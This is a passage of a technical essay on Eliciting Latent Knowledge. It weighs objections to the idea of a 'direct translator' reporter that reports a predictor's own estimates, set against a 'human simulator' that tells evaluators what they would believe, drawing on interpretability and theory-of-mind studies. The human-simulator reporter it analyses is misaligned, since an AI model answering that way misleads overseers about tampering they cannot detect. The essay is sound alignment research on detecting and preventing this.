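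Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for systems that pursue goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state completely. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent receives goals with up to n successive parts, where n is greater than 1. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

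√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points when n is 51 and at most 5 points when n is 201. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, n would have to be 101 to give the 10-point bound.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it cannot pursue together, so its action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. For instance, one goal might require an action to succeed at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other might require more than k successes. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates how often the action succeeds.

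Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method cannot work for agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action, because the best behaviour for such an agent is compatible with any transition probabilities.

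The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. This is a serious gap for the SmartVault, whose camera doesn't show everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly, and also proves that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model. A second gap, which Richens and colleagues note, is that their recovered model may not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. ARC's questions often depend on the direction of causation, such as whether the screen shows a diamond because a diamond is there.

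### A model in the behaviour and a variable in the network

Both theorems recover the model from behaviour, so they don't show whether it is a separable variable. The system may not even compute the model when making a single decision.

An enormous table that lists the best bet for every observation and every value of q would meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem as well as any network could. We could work out p by finding where the entries change from "no" to "yes". But no entry contains p, and looking up a bet involves no estimate of it. The world model exists only in the pattern across many entries. A reporter that received the table's internal state during a single lookup would have nothing to translate. It would have to look up many other entries and calculate p itself.

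Real networks are much too small to store such a table, which is a good reason to expect them to reuse some intermediate results. However, this argument is not part of either theorem. It also leaves open how tidy the intermediate results will be, because a few thousand overlapping heuristics would take much less space than the table too.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They recover an approximation to the true environment, which may differ from the agent's own picture of it. The same method can recover the agent's own picture if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that picture. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which the objection denies.

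The theorems therefore imply that a highly robust predictor must have some information about how the footage comes about, but they don't rule out that this information is fragmented or inseparable.

### Belief as a matter of degree

A real predictor probably lies somewhere between a clean set of variables and the enormous table, so it is worth asking how much structure an estimate needs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief:

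- Accuracy: what we read from the representation is mostly true on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent with each other, including when we rephrase a sentence, negate it or join it to another.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

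A representation can meet each of these criteria to a degree, and may do well on one but badly on another. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that read the truth of common facts with an accuracy of over 80%. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true statements about cities from false ones can change when the statements are negative. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief.

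Accuracy and coherence are poor tests for telling a direct translator from a human simulator. Accuracy is tested on questions with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that most Westerners believe the true answers to such questions. Their beliefs can also be coherent enough to pass the coherence test. The standards are more helpful for deciding whether the predictor has any estimate to translate. If a network meets them only in part, whether "direct translator" still makes sense depends on which one it falls short of.

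Low accuracy does not undermine the definition, because a direct translator reports the predictor's estimates even when they are wrong. However, researchers will find inaccurate estimates harder to recognise.

Low uniformity makes the direct translator more complicated. It has to read the diamond's location one way by day and another way by night, though it still reports the predictor's estimate each time. A training method biased towards simple reporters therefore becomes more likely to produce the human simulator, which doesn't have to handle these separate representations.

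Low use is more damaging, because if changing the supposed estimate makes no difference to the forecast, the reporter may have found a quantity that just happens to match the diamond's location. Its answers could be right, and even better than a person's, without translating anything the predictor used.

When coherence is low, two parts of the predictor may contain conflicting estimates of whether the diamond is in the room. If both affect the forecast, an honest reporter has no single estimate to report. We could weight each estimate by its effect on the forecast, or have the reporter state that they conflict. Either rule might be sensible, but we would be choosing a definition of the direct translator rather than finding a single estimate already in the predictor.

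"Direct translator" can therefore still be used as a matter of degree, for a particular question over a particular range of inputs. The degree would be the share of those inputs on which the predictor has a coherent estimate that affects its forecast. For the squares of an Othello board, that share appears to be high. For the diamond, it might be high on ordinary footage and much lower when someone has tampered with the camera in an unfamiliar way, because training does less to make the predictor's separate pieces agree on rare inputs. People are also most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar tampering, so the difference between the two reporters matters most there.

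## The objection that no single translation is the correct one

Even if the predictor has a tidy world model, with a few variables that its forecasts depend on, a direct translator still needs a correct mapping from those variables to human concepts. In the vault example, the correct mapping was easy to see because we had chosen the variables ourselves. Some critics argue that for a trained network, many mappings fit equally well and no fact about the network makes any of them the correct one.

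### When the categories do not line up

The simplest kind of ontology mismatch is a difference of scale. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, while the predictor represents the world as atoms and empty space. An honest reporter would need a long mapping from atoms to molecules, then to solid bodies, then to people, to say how many people are in a room, but the answer would not be in dispute.

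The predictor's categories could also be coarser than ours. It might forecast events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues expect that such a predictor could still forecast what individuals would say, but that training might then produce the human simulator. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like abstractions.

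ARC's borderline cases show how it would choose a mapping. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, a ship's owners replace every plank over many years. ARC doesn't much mind whether the reporter calls it the same ship. But as with the replaced chair, the reporter should explain that the ship looks the same because people choose new planks that resemble the old ones.

In another case, tiny machines control a man's neurons. Someone asks him for a random number and he says "7". ARC would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people have no more detailed account of such choices. But if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be clearly wrong to explain that he had learned it at school.

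In these cases, ARC maps a human concept to whatever explains what people use the concept to explain, so "miasma" refers to the virus that causes an ordinary outbreak. The rule is sensible, but training a reporter on labelled answers does nothing to enforce it.

### Making the labels come out true

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns things and properties to its words. If "diamond" means an egg, then "the diamond is in the room" is true whenever there is an egg in the room. Logicians call this model-theoretic truth, and we can often make a sentence true in this sense just by reinterpreting its words. Some critics of ELK describe training a reporter as a search for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the labellers' answers true. Nothing built into the search makes it more likely to find the interpretation we intended.

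A predictor with two relevant units is enough to show the problem. Unit u is 1 when the diamond is on its pedestal. Unit v is 1 when a convincing recording of the diamond has replaced the camera's picture. Here are two ways to map "The diamond is in the room" onto these units:

- Mapping A: the sentence is true when u = 1.
- Mapping B: the sentence is true when u = 1 or v = 1.

| Case | u | v | Label | Mapping A | Mapping B |
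|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Staff test the recording with the diamond in place | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond while the recording plays | 0 | 1 | None | No | Yes |

Both mappings fit all three labels, but they give different answers on the new case. Mapping B works like a translator, because it reads the predictor's own variables and contains no model of human reasoning, yet it gives the human simulator's answer in every row.

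The number of possible mappings grows very quickly with the number of units. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states. If the labels cover 500 of those states, 2⁵²⁴ yes-or-no mappings fit all the labels.

A more extreme reporter could work out what the labeller would say and then look for an interpretation that makes it true, choosing a different interpretation for each question. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. That interpretation may need infinitely many objects, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one will fit inside a given network. But people's beliefs can be consistent and still false, so consistency doesn't protect against this kind of reporter.

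The example shows only that the labels don't determine the mapping. We know that mapping A is correct because we decided what u and v stand for. To show that "direct translator" is poorly defined, critics must establish something stronger, that even someone who knew everything about the network and its surroundings would have no reason to prefer A to B.

### Concepts that further inquiry may not settle

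The human concept may itself be indefinite. A predictor that forecasts whether people will call something a tree has to learn the procedure they use to decide, which a good enough fake would fool. But people are trying to refer to actual trees, not to whatever they would call a tree, and they would change their minds about some cases if they studied more biology.

We could define "actually a tree" as whatever people would call a tree after unlimited study. But their opinions might never settle, or might settle differently depending on what they studied first. The predictor is also unlikely to compute their final opinion, since it forecasts what people do now.

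Jade is a real example. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that the name covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People kept using it for both, but they could reasonably have reserved it for one. Suppose that, before this discovery, a process had turned a lump of jadeite in the vault into nephrite, and someone had asked whether the jade was still there. The meaning of "jade" at the time may not have determined the answer.

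This is a good objection to a translator that has to answer every question, but a much weaker one when the question is whether the diamond is in the room. No reasonable refinement of "diamond" or "in the room" would count a diamond in a thief's bag abroad as being in the room. A reporter could answer when all reasonable refinements agree and point out the ambiguity when they don't. We would still need to decide which refinements are reasonable, but the answer about the diamond doesn't depend on fine judgements about which ones qualify.

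### Matching any network to any algorithm

The network's side of the mapping raises a problem philosophers have long discussed for computers and brains. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe early accounts in which a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues defend a stricter account based on causal abstraction, in which corresponding changes to the system and to the computation must also have corresponding effects.

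Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this stricter test also becomes trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. In the version they study, an "alignment map" converts a layer's activations into new variables without losing information. Researchers pair one of these variables, or a group of them, with a variable in the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy the paired variables from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The theorem is that a map with perfect agreement exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

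- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

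Roughly, the theorem works because the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A powerful enough map can therefore calculate the algorithm's variable itself and, after the swap, choose activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm and uses the network only to produce the answer.

Two algorithms could forecast the same footage, one by calculating where the diamond is and the other by calculating only how the scene will look to a person. If both meet the conditions, an unrestricted map can match either of them to the same predictor. We could then claim either that the predictor has an estimate of the diamond's location or that it has none.

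The experiments suggest that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the two larger models ever learned the task. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex map, agreement between model and algorithm reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

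On a simpler task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to detect when the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. The most complex map reached over 80% agreement when the network's weights were random. But when the algorithm's inner variable was a copy of the first input, agreement stayed at about 50% for every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. A perfect map may therefore exist but be hard to find.

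### Limiting the mapping's complexity

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own ability. This suggests that the maps depended on something the model had learned. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition behind this restriction but could not justify it formally. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but networks do not store everything that way.

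Simplicity also depends on which variables we start from. Mapping A reads one unit and mapping B reads two, so A seems simpler. But a predictor might have a single unit that is 1 when either u or v is 1, because this indicates that the screen will show a diamond. Mapping B would then need only that unit. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a circuit that we can describe accurately with two different sets of inner variables. One set records whether each of two pairs of inputs matches. The other records whether one pair matches and the circuit's final answer, from which we can work out whether the other pair matches.

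A strict limit could also exclude the correct mapping, which might be as long as the one from atoms to people.

We could instead require the mapping to work on new cases. In another Pythia experiment, a mapping trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names, so this requirement can rule out mappings that have memorised their training examples. But it can't rule out mapping B, which gives the right answer in every case the labellers get right.

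### Changing the variable and watching the effects

Interventions can separate A from B without a label for the difficult case. Suppose the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Changing u from 1 to 0 lowers the forecast weight. Changing v may change the forecast picture but leaves the weight the same. Under mapping B, setting v to 1 can change "The diamond is in the room" from false to true while the forecast weight is still that of an empty pedestal. A diamond would have changed the weight, so mapping B gives the sentence the wrong meaning. This test requires people to know how a diamond would affect the scale, but not whether one is there on a particular night.

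The triviality theorem still applies if this is the only requirement, because the theorem's maps also give the right results under intervention. We also have to limit the mapping, and even requiring it to be linear may be too weak. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The rest of the network ignores this unit. Another direction in the activations decides whether the next verb is singular or plural.

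A linear map can connect them, as in this example with invented numbers. Let g be −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and let n be −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. The map treats g + n as one variable and leaves g − n alone.

- "The man next to the counter" has g = −3 and n = −1, so the sum is −4 and the difference is −2.
- "The woman next to the counter" has g = 3 and n = −1, so the sum is 2.
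- If we copy the woman's sum into the man's sentence, g + n becomes 2 while g − n stays at −2. This gives g = 0 and n = 2, so the model switches from "is" to "are".

The map created the apparent connection between gender and the model's choice of singular or plural verbs. In the vault, a map could similarly connect a direction that tracks what a person would believe to one that controls the forecast weight. The person's belief would then seem to play the diamond's role in determining that weight.

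*Parasite Features* also reports using linear maps to find such false connections in trained models, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that a correct mapping must match under intervention, but that a match does not prove the mapping correct. In the imagined model, we can expose the false connection by deleting the extra unit and seeing that the model's outputs stay the same. Trained networks are harder to judge, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues have no full definition of when two directions work independently.

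Some of the remaining freedom in choosing a translation is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between a given pair of causal models are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions may not determine where the detailed model represents each variable. But if every acceptable mapping gives the same answer about the diamond, we don't need to choose between them to know what an honest reporter should say.

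### What could give an internal state its meaning

Philosophers have theories of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to neural networks. He wants to interpret networks in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as giving 80% probability to the claim that a chess move will win. Ideally, a "thought logging" system would record a network's most important attitudes over time. A direct translator does only part of this job, because it reports the predictor's estimates but not its goals.

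Chalmers starts from a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Given every physical fact about a man called Karl, how could we work out what he believes, wants and means? For a network, we would start from its weights, activations and training history, and perhaps facts about its environment. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories:

- Information: a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, which might be the conditions of training.
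- Use: a state represents something if it drives later processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

The information principle gives a reason to prefer mapping A that does not depend on labels. If thieves sometimes took the diamond behind a recording during the predictor's training, then u matched the diamond's location in those cases and "u or v" did not. This is a fact about the network's history even if no labeller noticed the thefts. If no such theft occurred, both conditions correlated perfectly with the diamond, so we need the use principle, which favours A because of the effects on the scale.

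But Chalmers doesn't claim that the two principles settle everything. Correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. He says it is widely believed that neither kind of theory is complete alone, and that theories increasingly combine them. He considers the Othello experiments stronger evidence than a probe alone because the researchers both read the network's representation of the board and changed it.

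Meaning may also depend on things outside the network. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The people there call it "water", but their word refers to their own liquid. By the same argument, two identical predictors that learned in different places could have estimates about different substances, and a reporter with access only to their activations could not determine which substance each estimate is about.

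Chalmers suggests either including the environment in the interpretation or using descriptions that depend only on the system's internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here". For the vault, "the clear, hard stone on the pedestal" would usually be enough, unless the question was whether someone had swapped the diamond for a perfect fake.

### Which questions have a definite translation

Restricting ELK to clear questions, as ARC does, addresses the human side of the mapping and removes most of the difficulty with trees and jade. It doesn't settle which part of the network the words refer to, since mapping B was a possible interpretation of a clear question. A limit on complexity can reduce the choice to a single mapping, but that mapping may be the wrong one.

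Requiring mappings to hold under intervention is the most effective way to restore a definite translator, provided that we also limit the mappings' complexity and check that the connections they use exist in the network's normal operation. This works best for things with several separate effects that the predictor has learned to forecast. For example, a diamond affects the picture, the scale and what the police find in the thief's bag, and it is hard for a wrong mapping to match all three. Questions about where an object is, or whether a recording has replaced the camera's picture, can therefore have a definite translation even if the predictor represents the world as atoms.

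If the predictor forecasts only the picture, and the diamond and a recording of it always have the same effects on that picture, there may be no reason to prefer one mapping over another. "Is it the same ship?" and "Was it miasma?" also have no definite translation in the hard cases, because the human concepts stop applying where the network's still apply. ARC's messy mismatches are the most serious remaining problem. A question about a person's safety might be clear to us, but if the predictor's categories don't match ours, the only mappings that pass every intervention might be so complicated that we couldn't tell whether the answer came from the network or from the mapping's own calculation.

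## The objection that models and humans share most of their concepts

The mapping problem is worst when a predictor's categories differ from ours. A different objection applies when they are similar, as they may be in the many networks that learn mainly from text people wrote and pictures people took. If a network represents diamonds much as we do, then reading its own representation of the diamond and simulating a person's beliefs about it might use the same internal machinery. There would then be little to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

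### One concept, two values

The objection is mistaken because sharing a concept doesn't require sharing beliefs about where it applies. Two people who disagree about whether there is a diamond in the vault must mean roughly the same thing by "diamond", or they wouldn't be disagreeing.

ARC's definitions already assume shared concepts in this sense, because both reporters fill in the nodes of the person's own Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues say the direct translator fills them in with what the person should believe, and the human simulator with what the person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two reporters could therefore give different probabilities for the same diamond in the example of the suspicious memory accesses.

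Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can distinguish a fact from someone's belief about it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested language models with such stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two endings, and we can ask about the same statement in each.

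| Does Noor see the swap? | "The pitcher contains oat milk", according to Noor | The same statement, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | False | False |
| No | True | False |

In the second version, a reader needs only one concept of oat milk but two values for the statement, one for what Noor believes and one for what is in the pitcher. A network could likewise use one representation of "diamond in the room" and hold separate values for its own estimate and for what an onlooker would think. Whether real networks do this, and whether they share our concepts as the objection assumes, are empirical questions.

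### How similar the concepts are

In the best-known argument for shared concepts, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They reason that images and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that learns enough about either should end up representing that world. They also argue that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations can support them all, which leaves general-purpose networks with less room to differ.

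The main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. A vision model processes a set of images, and a language model processes their captions. For each image and its caption, the measure finds the k images most similar to that image in the vision model and the k captions most similar to that caption in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the same image-caption pairs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to each other's. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though neither kind had learned from the other's data.

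Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher by chance. Some measures rise when a network has more units per layer, and searching more pairs of layers for the best match also raises the best score. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which items were matched between networks, to see what scores unrelated data would give. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

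Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so a model often had no very similar item to choose. With ten neighbours per item, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pairs instead, the score fell to 0.008. Two models of the same kind kept their agreement as the set grew. With more data, the vision and language models might make sensible but different choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption about the same make of car.

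*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that searching a larger set for the same number of neighbours is automatically a stricter test, so the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. This fits Koepke and colleagues' own reading, since they found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The models agree about broad categories but differ on detail. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues when the captions are informative enough, although vision and language models still agree far less than two models of the same kind do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to.

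These studies compare models with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier findings that networks resemble brains in some ways and that vision models judge similarity much as people do. A capable predictor would probably share broad concepts such as "diamond" and "room", but it is less clear that it would share the finer ones that separate a diamond from an excellent fake, or an ordinary memory access from the first step of an attack. Huh and colleagues note that different sensors capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour. The vault's predictor may likewise learn from signals that no person can read.

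Even if the hypothesis were entirely true, it would support the objection only weakly. Networks whose representations converge on reality would have concepts like ours where ours fit reality, but their representations would also be likely to conflict with our judgments about particular cases that we get wrong.

### Reading two beliefs from one network

Zhu and colleagues looked for separate values in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They gave it stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement that might be true or false. They trained probes on its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether the main character believed it.

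Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. For some individual heads, one probe could read both the truth of the statement and the character's belief. Both are therefore available in the network, although the truth of the statement is much easier to find.

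To see whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues added vectors to the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what the character believed. There were two possible answers to each question. These are the results for Mistral:

| Direction of the change | Correct when the character is right | Correct when the character is wrong |
|---|---|---|
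| No change | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

With its activations unchanged, the model did worse than guessing when the character was wrong, because it tended to give the true state of the world. The last direction doubled its accuracy in those cases but lowered it somewhat in the others. On DeepSeek-7B, a model of similar size, the same kind of change raised accuracy from 47% to 74%. The direction that worked best contrasts the character's belief with the truth, which would make no sense if the network had a single value for both. The third row is a reason for caution about probes, which could read the character's belief even though pushing the activations in the direction they had found made almost no difference.

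Similar probes work on a model that takes video as input, which is closer to the SmartVault. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes an experiment on LLaVA-Next-Video with characters in a simple two-dimensional grid. Many of the model's attention heads carried information about what the main character believed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that the representation of other people's beliefs is fragile and can shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while the representation of what is true is fairly stable.

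### How a model works out what a character believes

A probe does not show how the network arrives at a belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeats the work on a larger Llama model and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she has no way of knowing.

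According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels for each matching character, container and drink together at the word for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, "second". Later, it uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*, because the model goes back to an earlier word for something it stored there.

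The researchers tested this with activation patching. Suppose the right answer in another story is the first drink, which is tea. They copied activations from the end of that prompt into the end of the Bob and Carla prompt. If the activations contained the word "tea", the answer should change to "tea". If they contained only the label "first", the answer should change to "beer", which the other story never mentions. Copying from any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", and copying from layers after 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 test cases. A model that only associated Carla with coffee would be unlikely to behave this way.

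Another lookback concerns what the characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses that sentence to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. Replacing the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

On this account, the model stores who did what and who could see it, and works out a character's belief only when a question requires it. Similarly, the predictor might not compute what an onlooker in the vault would think about the diamond until that belief is needed. This would make the two reporters easier to distinguish, because the direct translator would read an existing estimate while the human simulator would have to start a new calculation.

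However, in stories like this one, a character either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so the stories show more about how a model tracks access to information than about how it separates a false belief from the truth.

### The same slot for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied that separation directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters on pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

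They first looked for a small set of directions in the activations, which they call a value slot, that controls the answer about Anna. When they copied the contents of those directions from an example with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. They then used the same directions on questions about the real cup and got 87–95% of the effect. So the objection is right that these models represent "blue" in the same way whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks it is.

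The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, where another set of directions, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines whether it answers with the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the real one. To test this, they took the router's contents from a context that described someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and inserted them into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. In every case, the answer changed to "blue", Anna's colour for the cup, and not to the colour from the other context. The opposite switch, from belief to reality, worked just as reliably with a second router.

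These could have been the kind of false connections that Sutter and colleagues warned about, so Steele and colleagues also removed each router while the model answered normally. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for belief reduced correct answers about Anna from 96% to 0%, and removing the router for reality reduced correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%. Removing a random set of directions had almost no effect.

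The evidence is limited because the sentences follow a few fixed patterns and one of the control tests failed on the Qwen models. There is also relevant information outside the slot, since a probe could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. Still, this is the clearest demonstration that a network can use the same concept for belief and reality while keeping a separate answer for each.

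Some models, however, confuse facts with a person's beliefs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that an AI research system designed and ran with goals set by people. In one example, a model that has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey is told that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then answer Los Angeles when asked where the final really is, or New Jersey when asked where James believes it is. Wang and colleagues found such errors in GPT, Gemini and Claude models as well as in smaller open ones.

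In Pythia-1B, a small language model, they traced the two abilities to different attention heads. Disabling one head reduced accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on the fact at 71%. Disabling three others reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The two abilities seem to compete to determine the answer. A reporter trained on such a network might therefore give the network's own estimate on some inputs and a person's belief on others, depending on which ability had more influence.

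### From a character to a human evaluator

The human simulator needs the beliefs of the person who evaluates the video, and a fictional character differs from that person in several ways.

Noor is wrong because she didn't see something. The evaluator in the vault may see the complete video and every action and still be wrong because he doesn't understand what the actions do. A model has to keep track of what Noor saw to predict her belief, but to predict the evaluator's, it has to reproduce how a person reasons from evidence, including the mistakes. A model could therefore be good at predicting beliefs like Noor's and bad at predicting beliefs like the evaluator's, or the reverse.

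The stories also state the relevant facts, such as that the coworker swapped the milk or that the cup is red. In the vault, the predictor has to infer from the actions that the diamond is gone. The experiments therefore show that a network can keep a stated fact separate from a stated belief, but they don't show that it would form its own estimate of a hidden fact and keep that estimate separate from a belief.

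A more serious problem is that a person who reads the whole story is right about everything in it. Zhu and colleagues call the true answer the "oracle" view, that of an all-knowing spectator, but any attentive reader would give the same answer. Their probe for truth could just as well be a probe for what a reader would believe. The experiments distinguish a character's beliefs from a reader's, but ELK requires distinguishing a reader's beliefs from the truth. To test this, researchers would need stories or videos that mislead the people who label them, along with good evidence that the model represents the truth.

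The studies answer the objection in its general form by showing that a network can share concepts with humans and still give different answers about a fact and about someone's belief. It would be odd if a network could do this for Noor's beliefs but could not, even in principle, do it for an evaluator's. Whether a given predictor does it for evaluators remains to be tested.

### When the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people

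Christiano and colleagues discuss a related worry in an appendix on *weight sharing*, where the reporter uses parts of the predictor instead of learning its own. A human simulator could use the predictor's model of people, and they think this is almost inevitable if the two networks train together. Christiano had treated this as the main danger in earlier writing.

ARC nevertheless chose to concentrate on a reporter that learns to simulate people by itself, without borrowing what the predictor knows about them. Borrowing can make a human simulator simpler, but if we found a way to stop it, the reporter could still build its own simulation, and this might be simpler than an honest translation. A method that stopped the reporter from simulating people by itself would have to rely on something other than simplicity. The two kinds of simulator are similar in most other respects, so Christiano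 and colleagues expect that such a method would probably prevent borrowing as well. A simulator that borrows nothing is also a more general example, because it can arise even when the predictor has no model of people.

ELK might be easier to solve if the predictor has to model people. One of ARC's proposals was to prefer the reporter that most shortens a description of the predictor. ARC hoped that a direct translator would capture much of what the predictor knows, so that someone who had the translator would need less information to describe the predictor. This fails if the predictor is very simple and the translator is long. But a predictor that has to model people and their senses can't be that simple, so the proposal might work.

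Christiano and colleagues doubt it, because either reporter fully describes how people answer questions and so shortens the human part of the predictor equally. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- The direct translator takes 50 pages to describe and saves 30 pages on the predictor's model of people.
- The human simulator takes 35 pages to describe and saves the same 30 pages.

The direct translator is still 15 pages behind, so it has to make up the difference by saving more on the rest of the predictor, just as it would if the predictor contained no people. Christiano and colleagues expect most attempts to exploit sharing to end up "treading water" in this way.

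They expect this but do not prove it, and their claim concerns a reporter that shares the predictor's model of people. Sharing concepts could help in another way. In the Game of Life, if the predictor already had a variable for each object, the direct translator would not need its long table of cell patterns. The human simulator would gain less, since it never needed the table. But if the predictor also had a model of how people reason, the simulator could become short too, and we would again have little reason to expect training to produce the direct translator.

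### When sharing leaves nothing to distinguish

The two reporters are the same for some questions about what people would believe. To answer "Would this video convince a guard?" or "Does this room look tidy to visitors?", a direct translator has to report what people would believe according to the predictor. But ELK is meant to solve other questions.

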